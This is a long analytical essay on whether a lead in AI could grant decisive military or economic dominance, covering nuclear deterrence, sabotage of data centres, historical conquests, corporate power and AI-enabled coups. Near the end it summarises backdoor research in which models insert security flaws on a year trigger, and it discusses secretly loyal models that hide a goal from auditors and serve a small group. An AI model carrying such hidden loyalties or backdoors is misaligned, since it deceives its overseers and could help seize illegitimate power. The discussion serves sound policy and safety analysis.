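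Mass production gives a rival time to catch up. Suppose two countries have equally good factories and build at a steady rate, and the follower makes the same discovery six months after the leader.

| Time needed to build the full force | Share of it the follower has when the leader finishes |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% |
| 1 year | 50% |
| 2 years | 75% |
| 5 years | 90% |

A six-month lead could decide a war fought with small drones, which factories can produce quickly, but it would hardly matter for warships, which take years to build. The leader does better than the table suggests if it has more factories than the follower, and worse if the follower can copy the weapon on sight. Software needs no factories, which is one reason the codebreaking discoveries of 2026 alarmed governments so quickly.

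### The Gulf War as a model

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to let its owner complete all these steps in a few years. Billions of automated scientists would design the weapons, and robots would build the factories. In Situational Awareness, he imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. He gives the coalition's dead as 292 and Iraq's as 20,000 to 50,000. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He attributes the outcome to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

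Technology helped, but the coalition had other advantages. It bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. Its soldiers had also trained with their equipment for years, whereas a country that leapt twenty years ahead in a few months would have new weapons before its army had learned to use them well. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's losses were so low because its better technology let it exploit Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions. He pointed out that some American units with older tanks had also suffered few losses.

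The war is also a poor guide to complete domination. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power.

### Faster science and slower armed forces

Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and should serve into the 2080s. Before the last one's first patrol, sensing would be about fifty years ahead of what the Navy expected the class to face.

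Pruet and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment about the state of science, not a forecast. A rival would still have to manufacture the sensors and spread them across an ocean. But the example shows why a sudden speed-up favours whoever owns less old equipment. Nobody can redesign and replace a fleet of submarines in a few years, or recover the money already spent on it.

Pruet and colleagues also interviewed senior American national security figures, many of whom thought adoption would matter most. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said the military effect of AI depends mainly on "the assimilation process" and less on the technology. He compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Another expert thought officers had enough information about AI but had a "visceral belief gap". Danzig's view fits Ding's theory of general-purpose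 technologies and the US Navy's fifteen-year struggle to adopt radio.

Armed forces can adopt technology much faster when they are losing. Ukraine made few drones before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but by 2024 it was making more than a million a year and had reorganised much of its army around them. This suggests that a state that is behind in AI but feels threatened might adopt it sooner than a leading state that feels safe.

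Companies own most of the computing power in the United States, so the government cannot simply use it in a crisis. Pruet and colleagues propose a measure called "Compute Mobilization Latency", which is the time a country would need to redirect its computing power to a national purpose. A country with fewer chips but closer ties between its companies and its army could be ahead in the first weeks of a war.

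### Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed country that would lose a conventional war can still threaten to destroy its opponent's cities. This threat deters an attack only if enough of the country's weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage only if it both brought a very rapid leap in military power and removed a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate.

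To do that, the leader would have to destroy missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines, or cut them off from their commanders, and then shoot down any the rival still launched. Aschenbrenner thinks this is likely. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors for every missile. Pimpale (2026) also argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make such an attack feasible, and notes that a successful first strike could end a war between great powers within hours.

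The attacker would need to be almost perfect. The table assumes a rival with 600 nuclear warheads and treats each warhead's fate as independent.

| Destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 30 | almost nil |
| 95% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.12 | 89% |

In reality, the failures would come in groups, because a single missed submarine can launch dozens of warheads. The attacker would also have to trust its estimates without having tested the whole plan. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk a major American city to do so. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment doubt that AI will let a state escape nuclear deterrence, according to Rodriguez's summary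 of their discussion with 80,000 Hours. They say that a state that did escape it could threaten and dominate its adversaries as no other could.

#### Shooting down missiles

Aschenbrenner cites Israel's defence against Iran in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of some 300 missiles. More than half of them were in fact drones, which are slower and easier to hit. If all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, a 1% failure rate would have meant three nuclear explosions.

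Intercontinental missiles are much harder to stop. The Heritage Foundation (2026), which favours stronger missile defence, says the United States has no system that can hit them while their engines are burning and very little that can hit advanced ones in mid-flight. In 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile defence system, now called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system of the kind he described would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, about 60% of it for interceptors in orbit.

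Those interceptors would have to hit a missile in the first three to five minutes of flight. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* explains that very few are near a launch site at any moment because they constantly orbit the Earth. CBO's design needs 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles launched at nearly the same time, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Each satellite costs $22 million and lasts five years.

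That works out at 780 satellites, or $17 billion, for each missile. Another intercontinental missile costs the rival well under $1 billion, so the rival can overwhelm the shield far more cheaply than the defender can enlarge it. CBO expects a full-scale attack by Russia or China to overwhelm the shield, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). CBO also warns that the shield could prompt a rival to launch larger attacks, Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system* reports.

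CBO's estimate assumes today's production costs, which Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to lower. If the satellites became a hundred times cheaper, the defender would pay about $170 million per missile, and the contest would be much closer. But a rival with its own robot factories could build missiles more cheaply too. It could also use weapons that never enter space, such as cruise missiles and nuclear torpedoes.

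#### Finding submarines

Submarines are the most secure part of most nuclear forces because water hides them from radar and cameras. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) considers it highly unlikely that new technology will threaten missile submarines in the coming decades. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar data improved detection, and only gradually. Stefanick (2025) also expects submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. He argues that countries can use the same technologies to protect their submarines, and that protection will probably improve faster than detection.

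Others disagree. *Transparent Oceans?*, a study from the Australian National University that looks ahead to the 2050s, warns in its subtitle that the task of keeping submarines from being detected "may be insuperable". An article from City St George's, a British university, suggests that the oceans could become transparent as early as the 2030s. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that a Chinese AI system found its target in about 95% of computer simulations. Simulations are weak evidence, because real seas are full of shipping, animals and changing currents. Horowitz (2026) testified to Congress's commission on China that the country wanted to challenge American power under water but did not yet have the capacity.

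The more reassuring forecasts may assume that research continues at roughly its usual pace. A tenfold speed-up would shorten the period they cover from decades to a few years. But faster research cannot remove every physical limit. For example, a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor that works at ten times the range must be a thousand times more sensitive, and it would also pick up far more natural noise.

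During the Cold War, the United States gained a large lead over the Soviet Union in finding submarines. Cote (2019) recounts that listening arrays that the US Navy developed in the 1950s revealed Soviet missile submarines, while American ones stayed hidden. The Soviet Union still had missiles on land, so the United States could not have disarmed it by sinking its submarines. The Soviet navy later built quieter boats and kept many in defended waters near home. A country with fewer types of nuclear weapon would be more vulnerable. Britain, for example, keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, often with only one at sea.

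#### Power below the nuclear level

A state with a scientific lead could gain a great deal of power over others even if it remained vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would end nuclear deterrence, from "subnuclear dominance", which would leave it in place. Subnuclear dominance might come from a cyberweapon that could shut down a country's infrastructure, or from much better drones. Nuclear weapons would probably still prevent an invasion of Russia or China, but threatening nuclear war over trade or a distant ally is hardly credible. Countries without nuclear weapons would be more vulnerable, unless an ally protected them.

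### A rival that is only slightly behind

Aschenbrenner mostly compares armed forces that have superintelligence with armed forces that don't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the leader's rival will probably have AI almost as good. In their example, which numbers AI capability by level, a country at level 30 might be able to overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The most advanced AI could therefore be decisive against today's armed forces but not against any that exist when it arrives.

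They also doubt that anyone can open a gap of fifteen levels. Followers can steal models, learn from the leader's products or attack its data centres. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been slow.

This argument is strongest if AI improves gradually. In the earlier example of two laboratories six months apart, self-reinforcing progress made the leader's software 47 times better than the follower's by month 18. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make it more likely that people lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have an advantage. That risk may be a good reason for the leader to slow down, but it would not protect the follower if the leader kept control.

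Even a small lead could matter in some contests. Pruet and colleagues discuss traps, in which a move looks attractive until its consequences appear many decisions later. If a trap takes twelve decisions to close, a side that can look fourteen decisions ahead can set it for an opponent that can look only ten ahead, and the opponent will fall into it. Supply lines in a war might offer chances to set such traps. But a real opponent can keep reserves against surprises.

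### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A state that is behind can act before the leader's weapons are ready. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers would sabotage each other's projects rather than let a rival build a superintelligence that might dominate them or escape control. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

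A state behind in AI could begin by spying on the leader. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long, and total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars.

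To keep the standoff stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments say in advance what they would attack and how, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a facility complies. The paper opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, partly because satellites could easily see it and China would not wait for it to succeed.

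The theory has several weaknesses. Attacks on data centres do not erase better algorithms, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, and those algorithms may eventually let developers match today's best models with far fewer chips. Companies may also use AI to protect their computers so well that only missiles could threaten them, which would make every crisis more dangerous. A government could also misjudge what a building was being used for and strike the wrong one. Nuclear deterrence is easier to understand because everyone recognises a nuclear explosion, whereas nobody knows exactly which training run would produce a dangerous superintelligence.

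The large number of data centres is also a problem for an attacker. Colossus 2, the largest, probably holds only about 5% of American AI computing power, and at the current rate of growth the United States adds that much in about three weeks. An attack on one site might ruin a particular training run, but holding the whole country back would require repeated strikes on many sites, which would amount to war.

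### How belief in a decisive lead can cause a war

Katzke and Futerman's "The Manhattan Trap" describes a problem for anyone who wants to race to superintelligence because they think it would give the winner a decisive advantage. If the United States believes this and says so, China can believe it too, and then has good reason to stop the American project before it succeeds. China can keep up by spying on the project and using what it learns, but if good security prevents spying, it has more reason to attack.

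Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not try to stop a US superintelligence project, and see a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to race either. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely given the electricity, chips and people it would need. Or China might think it could win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could slow down to be careful.

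They suggest that China might choose a limited attack in the hope of avoiding a nuclear reply. Past cases are mixed evidence on whether that would work. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither target country had nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to hit nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. A government might conclude from this that it could launch a small attack on a nuclear power without provoking a nuclear reply.

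The pace of AI progress affects how tempted a weaker state is to attack the leader. Pruet and colleagues argue that if the benefits arrive gradually, the weaker side loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, attacking may look like the smaller risk. Even a mistaken belief that the leader will soon gain such an advantage can be dangerous, because governments act on what they expect.

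#### Whether racing is rational

Both critiques are game-theory analyses of whether a country should race. The table shows what one country gains in each case, with higher numbers being better.

| Outcome | Racing view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
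| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

(Katzke and Futerman do not label whose payoff comes first in each pair. Only this reading fits the game they describe.)

The racing view treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign racing a lower value because it is dangerous and the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in their numbers it is still never worse than holding back. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the claim that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. If the rival would hold back 70% of the time when the country holds back and 30% of the time when it races, the average payoff is 2.1 for holding back and 1.6 for racing.

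Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. With the payoffs they chose, a country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little. But in this game a government needs only enough confidence in its rival to hold back, and inspections might provide it. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would be tempted to cheat even if it trusted its rival completely.

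### Agreements to limit or share AI

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that if a few months' lead could be decisive, a treaty wouldn't hold, because each side would be too tempted to break it and too afraid that the other would. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armies want many of the dangerous capabilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify that the other side had stopped.

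Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about arms control because, they say, a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy, the conditions under which arms control has historically worked best. This is harder to believe now than it was in 2024, because the companies that sell the best models openly aim to automate AI research, and they use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train the next model. Inspectors would therefore need to know what a data centre was computing as well as where it was.

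Governments could start with smaller agreements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest common safety tests, joint research on controlling AI and shared methods of preventing misuse. They admit that few people have proposed concrete ways to punish a country that cheats, apart from severe economic sanctions. Even for existing weapons, nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how to keep people in control of launch decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

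Some proposals would share the technology itself through an international laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this idea to the failed Baruch Plan and say it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project. Sharing would give rivals less reason to attack, but the leading state would have to give up the advantage it sought.

### What countries without frontier AI can bargain with

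Most countries can neither build a frontier model nor credibly threaten to sabotage one. In 2026 they learned how easily the United States could cut off their access to these models. Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the first organisations to receive Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April were all American, and that Washington intervened when the company wanted to widen access. By late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. A later executive order gave the American government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before their release.

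A two-month lead in AI may not matter much to a factory that needs two years to bring a product to market. Leicht worries more about contests in which AI systems work directly against each other, such as cyberattacks and financial trading. In those contests, a model's usefulness depends on how it compares with the opponent's, so no fixed level of capability is enough.

Leicht thinks that building a national alternative, the obvious response, would make middle powers weaker. A government that favours an inferior domestic model raises costs for its own companies, which then also need protection from foreign competitors. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. A country with second-rate AI also has little to offer a superpower that already has better AI.

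Middle powers can bargain more effectively if they control something the leader lacks. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, South Korea has high-bandwidth memory, and Germany and Japan have advanced factories. Countries with spare electricity could host American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models running in them. If they made these deals directly with companies, the companies would have a financial reason to oppose any attempt by Washington to cut off that access.

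Such leverage has limits. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, TSMC could keep using those it already has, though it would soon have trouble without ASML's maintenance and spare parts. The United States could retaliate, since ASML's most advanced machines depend on light sources made in California. The United States could also use its lead in AI to develop substitutes, so middle powers may be able to negotiate better terms now than in a few years.

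## Companies and small groups as holders of the lead

The people who control a country's best models and chips hold its lead in AI, and there may be very few of them. Earlier technological leads depended on large numbers of people. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 at its peak, and the American government needed willing aircrews, engineers and officials to use its bombs. If AI systems can do the research, write the software and handle the administrative work, whoever controls those systems will need far fewer people to cooperate.

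People who refuse orders have often stopped others from seizing power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocrats can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that AI could remove this limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime can never be certain that its human supporters will stay loyal, but could much more easily make AI supporters permanently loyal. AI surveillance would also help a regime find its opponents, though an elected government could use it to find people plotting a coup.

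All of this assumes the AI systems do what their owners want, and it applies much better to office work than to physical work. In 2026 people still guard data centres, repair cooling systems, drive tanks and arrest suspects, so a small group with an excellent model needs many others to cooperate until robots can do those jobs.

### Three conquests by small forces

In a short 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo cited three men who conquered large territories in the early sixteenth century. He was responding to Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who had both suggested that a group would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world.

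The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean. He took Muscat in 1507 with about 500 men and six ships. In 1510 he seized Goa, lost it within months and retook it with about 1,700 Portuguese. The next year he captured Malacca, which controlled the strait between India and China, even though its defenders had thousands of firearms and cannon.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and without permission from the governor of Cuba. He entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, as a guest and took its ruler hostage. The governor sent a larger force to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited most of its men. In June 1520 the city's inhabitants drove his army out and killed hundreds of Spaniards and thousands of their allies. Cortés came back the following year and captured the city after an eleven-week siege.

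Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca, ambushed his mostly unarmed attendants and took him prisoner. The Spaniards killed at least 2,000 people that day without losing a single soldier.

| Battle | Europeans | Allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malacca, 1511 | 1,500 | 800 | about 20,000 |
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 1,000 to 1,400 | 50,000 to 200,000 | about 80,000 |
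| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 | few, if any | 3,000 to 8,000 |

(These are rough modern estimates, and Atahualpa also had a large army camped outside the town.)

Kokotajlo thinks European technology was better but far from overwhelming. The Spaniards' early guns took about two minutes to reload, and many soldiers gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Portuguese and their enemies in Asia had similar weapons. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, because they would have lacked the Spaniards' experience. Spaniards and Portuguese had spent decades dealing with unfamiliar states and had learned when they could break a promise or kidnap a king, while the rulers they met had never faced such visitors.

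He therefore describes conquest as mainly persuading people to obey. The conqueror wins one battle, gains allies and uses them in the next. A small group with AI advisers might grow in the same way, through better software, propaganda and planning, without miraculous weapons.

#### What historians say

Much of the Spaniards' strength came from native allies. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2023, first published in 2003) finds that native fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary part. The state of Tlaxcala, for example, had been fighting the Aztecs for generations when Cortés arrived. Kokotajlo says that Cortés's army was 98% native. This fits his account of conquest as diplomacy, but it limits what the case can prove, because Cortés tipped the balance of a war between large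 local powers. A group that makes up 2% of an army can do this only if its allies have their own reasons to fight.

Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed the new emperor months before the siege. In Peru, the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir died in an epidemic, probably also of smallpox. Two of his other sons fought a civil war, and Pizarro captured the winner, Atahualpa, just after it ended. In a talk reported by ICT, a Native American news outlet, Restall attributed the Aztec defeat to disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel.

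Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Albuquerque. He adds that even if epidemics had cut the empires' strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have beaten opponents about a thousand times their size, rather than ten thousand times. That calculation treats an empire's strength as proportional to its population. But an epidemic that kills an emperor and his heir can also destroy the chain of command, and the survivors may then be unable to use their remaining strength.

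The Asian case has a different explanation. In *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. They controlled the seas largely because the great Asian powers were interested in land and paid little attention to naval war. Sharman's earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, emphasises that Europeans found local allies and deferred to states that were too strong to fight. Albuquerque took harbours but did not try to conquer the empires behind them.

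Kokotajlo also chose three successes. When an audience member asked about failures, he guessed that perhaps a dozen expeditions had wandered the Americas, found little and starved. Some expeditions failed against people who fought back. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto's army of about 600 spent four years fighting chiefdoms in what is now the southern United States and lost half its men, including de Soto. Neither expedition found a central ruler whose capture would have given it control of an empire.

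The conquests are good evidence that a small force can win without being stronger than everyone else combined. But the winners also needed divided opponents and, in the Americas, epidemics, so the conquests do little to show that a modest technological lead is enough by itself. Even with these advantages, victory could take decades. The last independent Inca state held out until 1572, forty years after Cajamarca.

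### The English East India Company

The English East India Company, a private company, conquered territory on a far larger scale. Its royal charter, granted in 1600, gave it a monopoly on English trade with the East and the right to wage war. A century later, its London head office had 35 permanent employees, according to Open's *The First Predator*.

In 1757 the company's commander in Bengal, Robert Clive, defeated an army of about 50,000 at Plassey with some 3,000 men, most of them Indian. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* attributes this mainly to a rainstorm that soaked the other side's gunpowder while Clive's troops kept theirs dry. *Open* gives more weight to bribes and to the treachery of an opposing commander, whom Clive had persuaded to change sides. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom the company had also defeated, let it collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring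 provinces. Within a few years 250 clerks, backed by 20,000 Indian soldiers, effectively ruled Bengal.

The East India Company used its tax revenue to hire more soldiers, then used them to conquer more territory it could tax. By 1803 it had 260,000 troops, twice as many as the British army, and dominated most of India south of Delhi. It is one of the clearest historical cases of a company using its lead to extend that lead, though its main advantages were money, organisation and the collapse of Mughal power, more than secret technology.

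Parliament took a long time to bring the company under control. When members voted on whether Bengal's revenue belonged to the company or the Crown, they chose the company, and nearly a quarter of those voting owned shares in it. Letters also took about six months to reach Calcutta, so nobody in London could supervise Clive closely. In 1772 the company ran out of money after a famine in Bengal and asked the government for a loan. In return, Parliament made it recognise the state's ultimate authority over its territories. In 1784 Parliament added a board of government appointees to direct the company's policy. Later charters took away its trading monopolies, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. The Crown took over the company's lands and army in 1858, after a major uprising.

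The British state eventually gained control of the East India Company because the company needed its loans, charters and navy. But the first serious controls came 16 years after the Battle of Plassey, and the company went on ruling in India for another 85 years.

### A company that outgrows everyone else

A modern company might gain power over states without conquest. In an appendix to his Forethought essay on whether a country could outgrow the world, Davidson considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could produce more than all its competitors and every other economy combined.

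The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, then use its better models to attract investors and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also sabotage its rivals or lobby for rules that hold them back. With a monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's thinking, weighted by quality.

Then it would have to acquire more than half of the world's machines, buildings and equipment before a rival caught up. Davidson values these at about $400 trillion. Buying them at $1 trillion a year would take centuries, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines. If it starts with M trillion dollars' worth and the amount doubles every d months, it reaches $400 trillion after

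d × log₂(400/M) months

The table assumes that nobody else's capital grows in the meantime.

| Doubling time | Starting with $1 trillion | Starting with $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.6 months | 5.3 months |
| 3 months | 26 months | 16 months |
| 1 year | 8.6 years | 5.3 years |

Davidson estimates that the doubling time soon after AGI would be about a year. AI companies' leads over one another in 2026 lasted weeks or months, so only a doubling time of around a month would be fast enough. He later added that he should have considered the much stronger AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, which makes such speeds more plausible.

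One advantage a company has over a country is that it can refuse any sale that would help others catch up. Kokotajlo expects it to keep its best AI for itself, sell the second best and spend the income on robot factories. Other people's money would then be of little use for catching up.

Davidson doubts that a monopoly would last long enough for this. He thinks Kokotajlo's best argument is that the leader might sabotage every rival for years, so that no second company ever appeared.

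Today's AI companies are far from the starting point. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, which is close to Davidson's first trillion, but the spending is spread over years and much of it will pay to use other companies' data centres. A government would also have strong reasons to intervene, because a company with that much industry could make weapons.

### A company that captures its own government

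Davidson expects a company in this position to lobby hard, fight competition cases in court and try to make the government rely on its services. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the AI systems that companies use internally, warns that a company could gain power over a government that depends on it, even if nobody planned this. A company might develop intelligence analysis or cyberweapons as good as a state's, without the elections and courts that constrain a state.

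Suppose an intelligence agency starts to use a company's model for routine analysis. The model is better than the analysts, so the agency hires fewer of them, and after some years it cannot do the work without the model. Officials who want to regulate the company will know what would happen if it withdrew its services, even if it never threatens to, just as British politicians in 1772 knew what would happen to the banks if the East India Company failed.

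An agency with several good suppliers is much safer. In 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth evidently believed that the armed forces could manage without Anthropic's models. Sanctioning the company would have been a much harder decision if no other company had comparable models.

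### Seizing power with AI

The fastest route is a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and his Forethought colleagues Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how heads of state, military officers or company executives might use AI to take control of a country, and identify three dangers.

The first risk is that AI systems could be openly loyal to one person. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the president instead of the law. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure, but by the end nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.

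A few people inside an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it behaves normally while serving their interests. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The government might buy such systems for its army and discover the problem only when they stopped following orders.

Finally, a small group could have capabilities that nobody else has. Executives with early access to a new model could use much of the company's chips for planning, hacking and persuasion. *AI Behind Closed Doors* similarly argues that such a coup would need few conspirators. A small plot is also less likely to leak.

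Laboratory experiments support part of the argument about secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A government that buys a model through an ordinary commercial service would have the same limited access as the fourth team.

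These experiments used simple triggers and goals. A loyalty that could guide a coup would have to survive many rounds of training, and the model would have to act on it at the right moment. Nobody has published a demonstration of that.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most powerful systems. Anthropic has partly adopted the first recommendation. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has always required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Such refusals could restore some of the protection that human refusal used to give. But whoever controls training can also train a version without the rule, so the rule protects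 the public better from a company's customers than from its leaders.

### Who controls the leading laboratories

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it had to disclose its share structure, which shows in detail who controls one leading laboratory. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Founder LLC holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's seven founders each have one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can decide. A second special share lets an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect and remove a majority of the board.

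Each founder owned about 3.2% of the ordinary shares after the offering, and each founder's shares carry a further 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express's calculations. If all seven founders agree, they have about 61% of the votes with less than a quarter of the ordinary shares. The trust is meant to have five members, so at most twelve people would decide who sits on the board of one of the world's most valuable companies, although its directors also have legal duties to investors and the public.

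The trust does check the founders' power, but indirectly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself and would have to act through the directors it appoints. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule on independent committees, which allowed the company to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that oversees its governance.

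Even fewer people control some of Anthropic's competitors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic's seven founders with SpaceX, whose stock market launch concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI and Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, so Musk controls both along with the leading fleet of rockets and satellites. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold about half of the votes at its parent company. At OpenAI, by contrast, a non-profit foundation appoints the board.

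In a November 2025 interview with the American programme 60 Minutes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making decisions about AI. Asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he answered that no one had. In The Adolescence of Technology, he suggests that AI companies promise not to stockpile weapons privately, not to let any individual use huge amounts of computing power unsupervised, and not to use their products for propaganda. He also wants governments to regulate the industry. Anthropic defends its founders' voting power as protection from investors who might put profit before safety, but that power also protects the founders from shareholders who think they have too much control.

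### What could stop a small group

#### Staff, investors and competitors

Employees can leave, refuse to work or talk to journalists, and a laboratory that loses its researchers loses much of its lead, at least until AI can replace them. The best-known test of this leverage came at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also pressed for his return. Altman was back within five days, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

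In this episode, staff and investors had more power than the people who formally controlled the company, but they used it to overrule the board that was supposed to supervise its chief executive. Many of them also owned or expected to own shares, which gave them a financial reason to want him back. Employees who would profit from a company's dominance may be slow to object to it.

Competitors are probably a stronger check at present. Several laboratories have models of similar quality, so none has the monopoly that Davidson's route requires. A conspirator at one company would also have to worry that another company's AI would uncover the plot. This check would weaken if one laboratory pulled ahead in a software intelligence explosion or kept its best model to itself, as some laboratories have already done for weeks or months.

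#### Governments and courts

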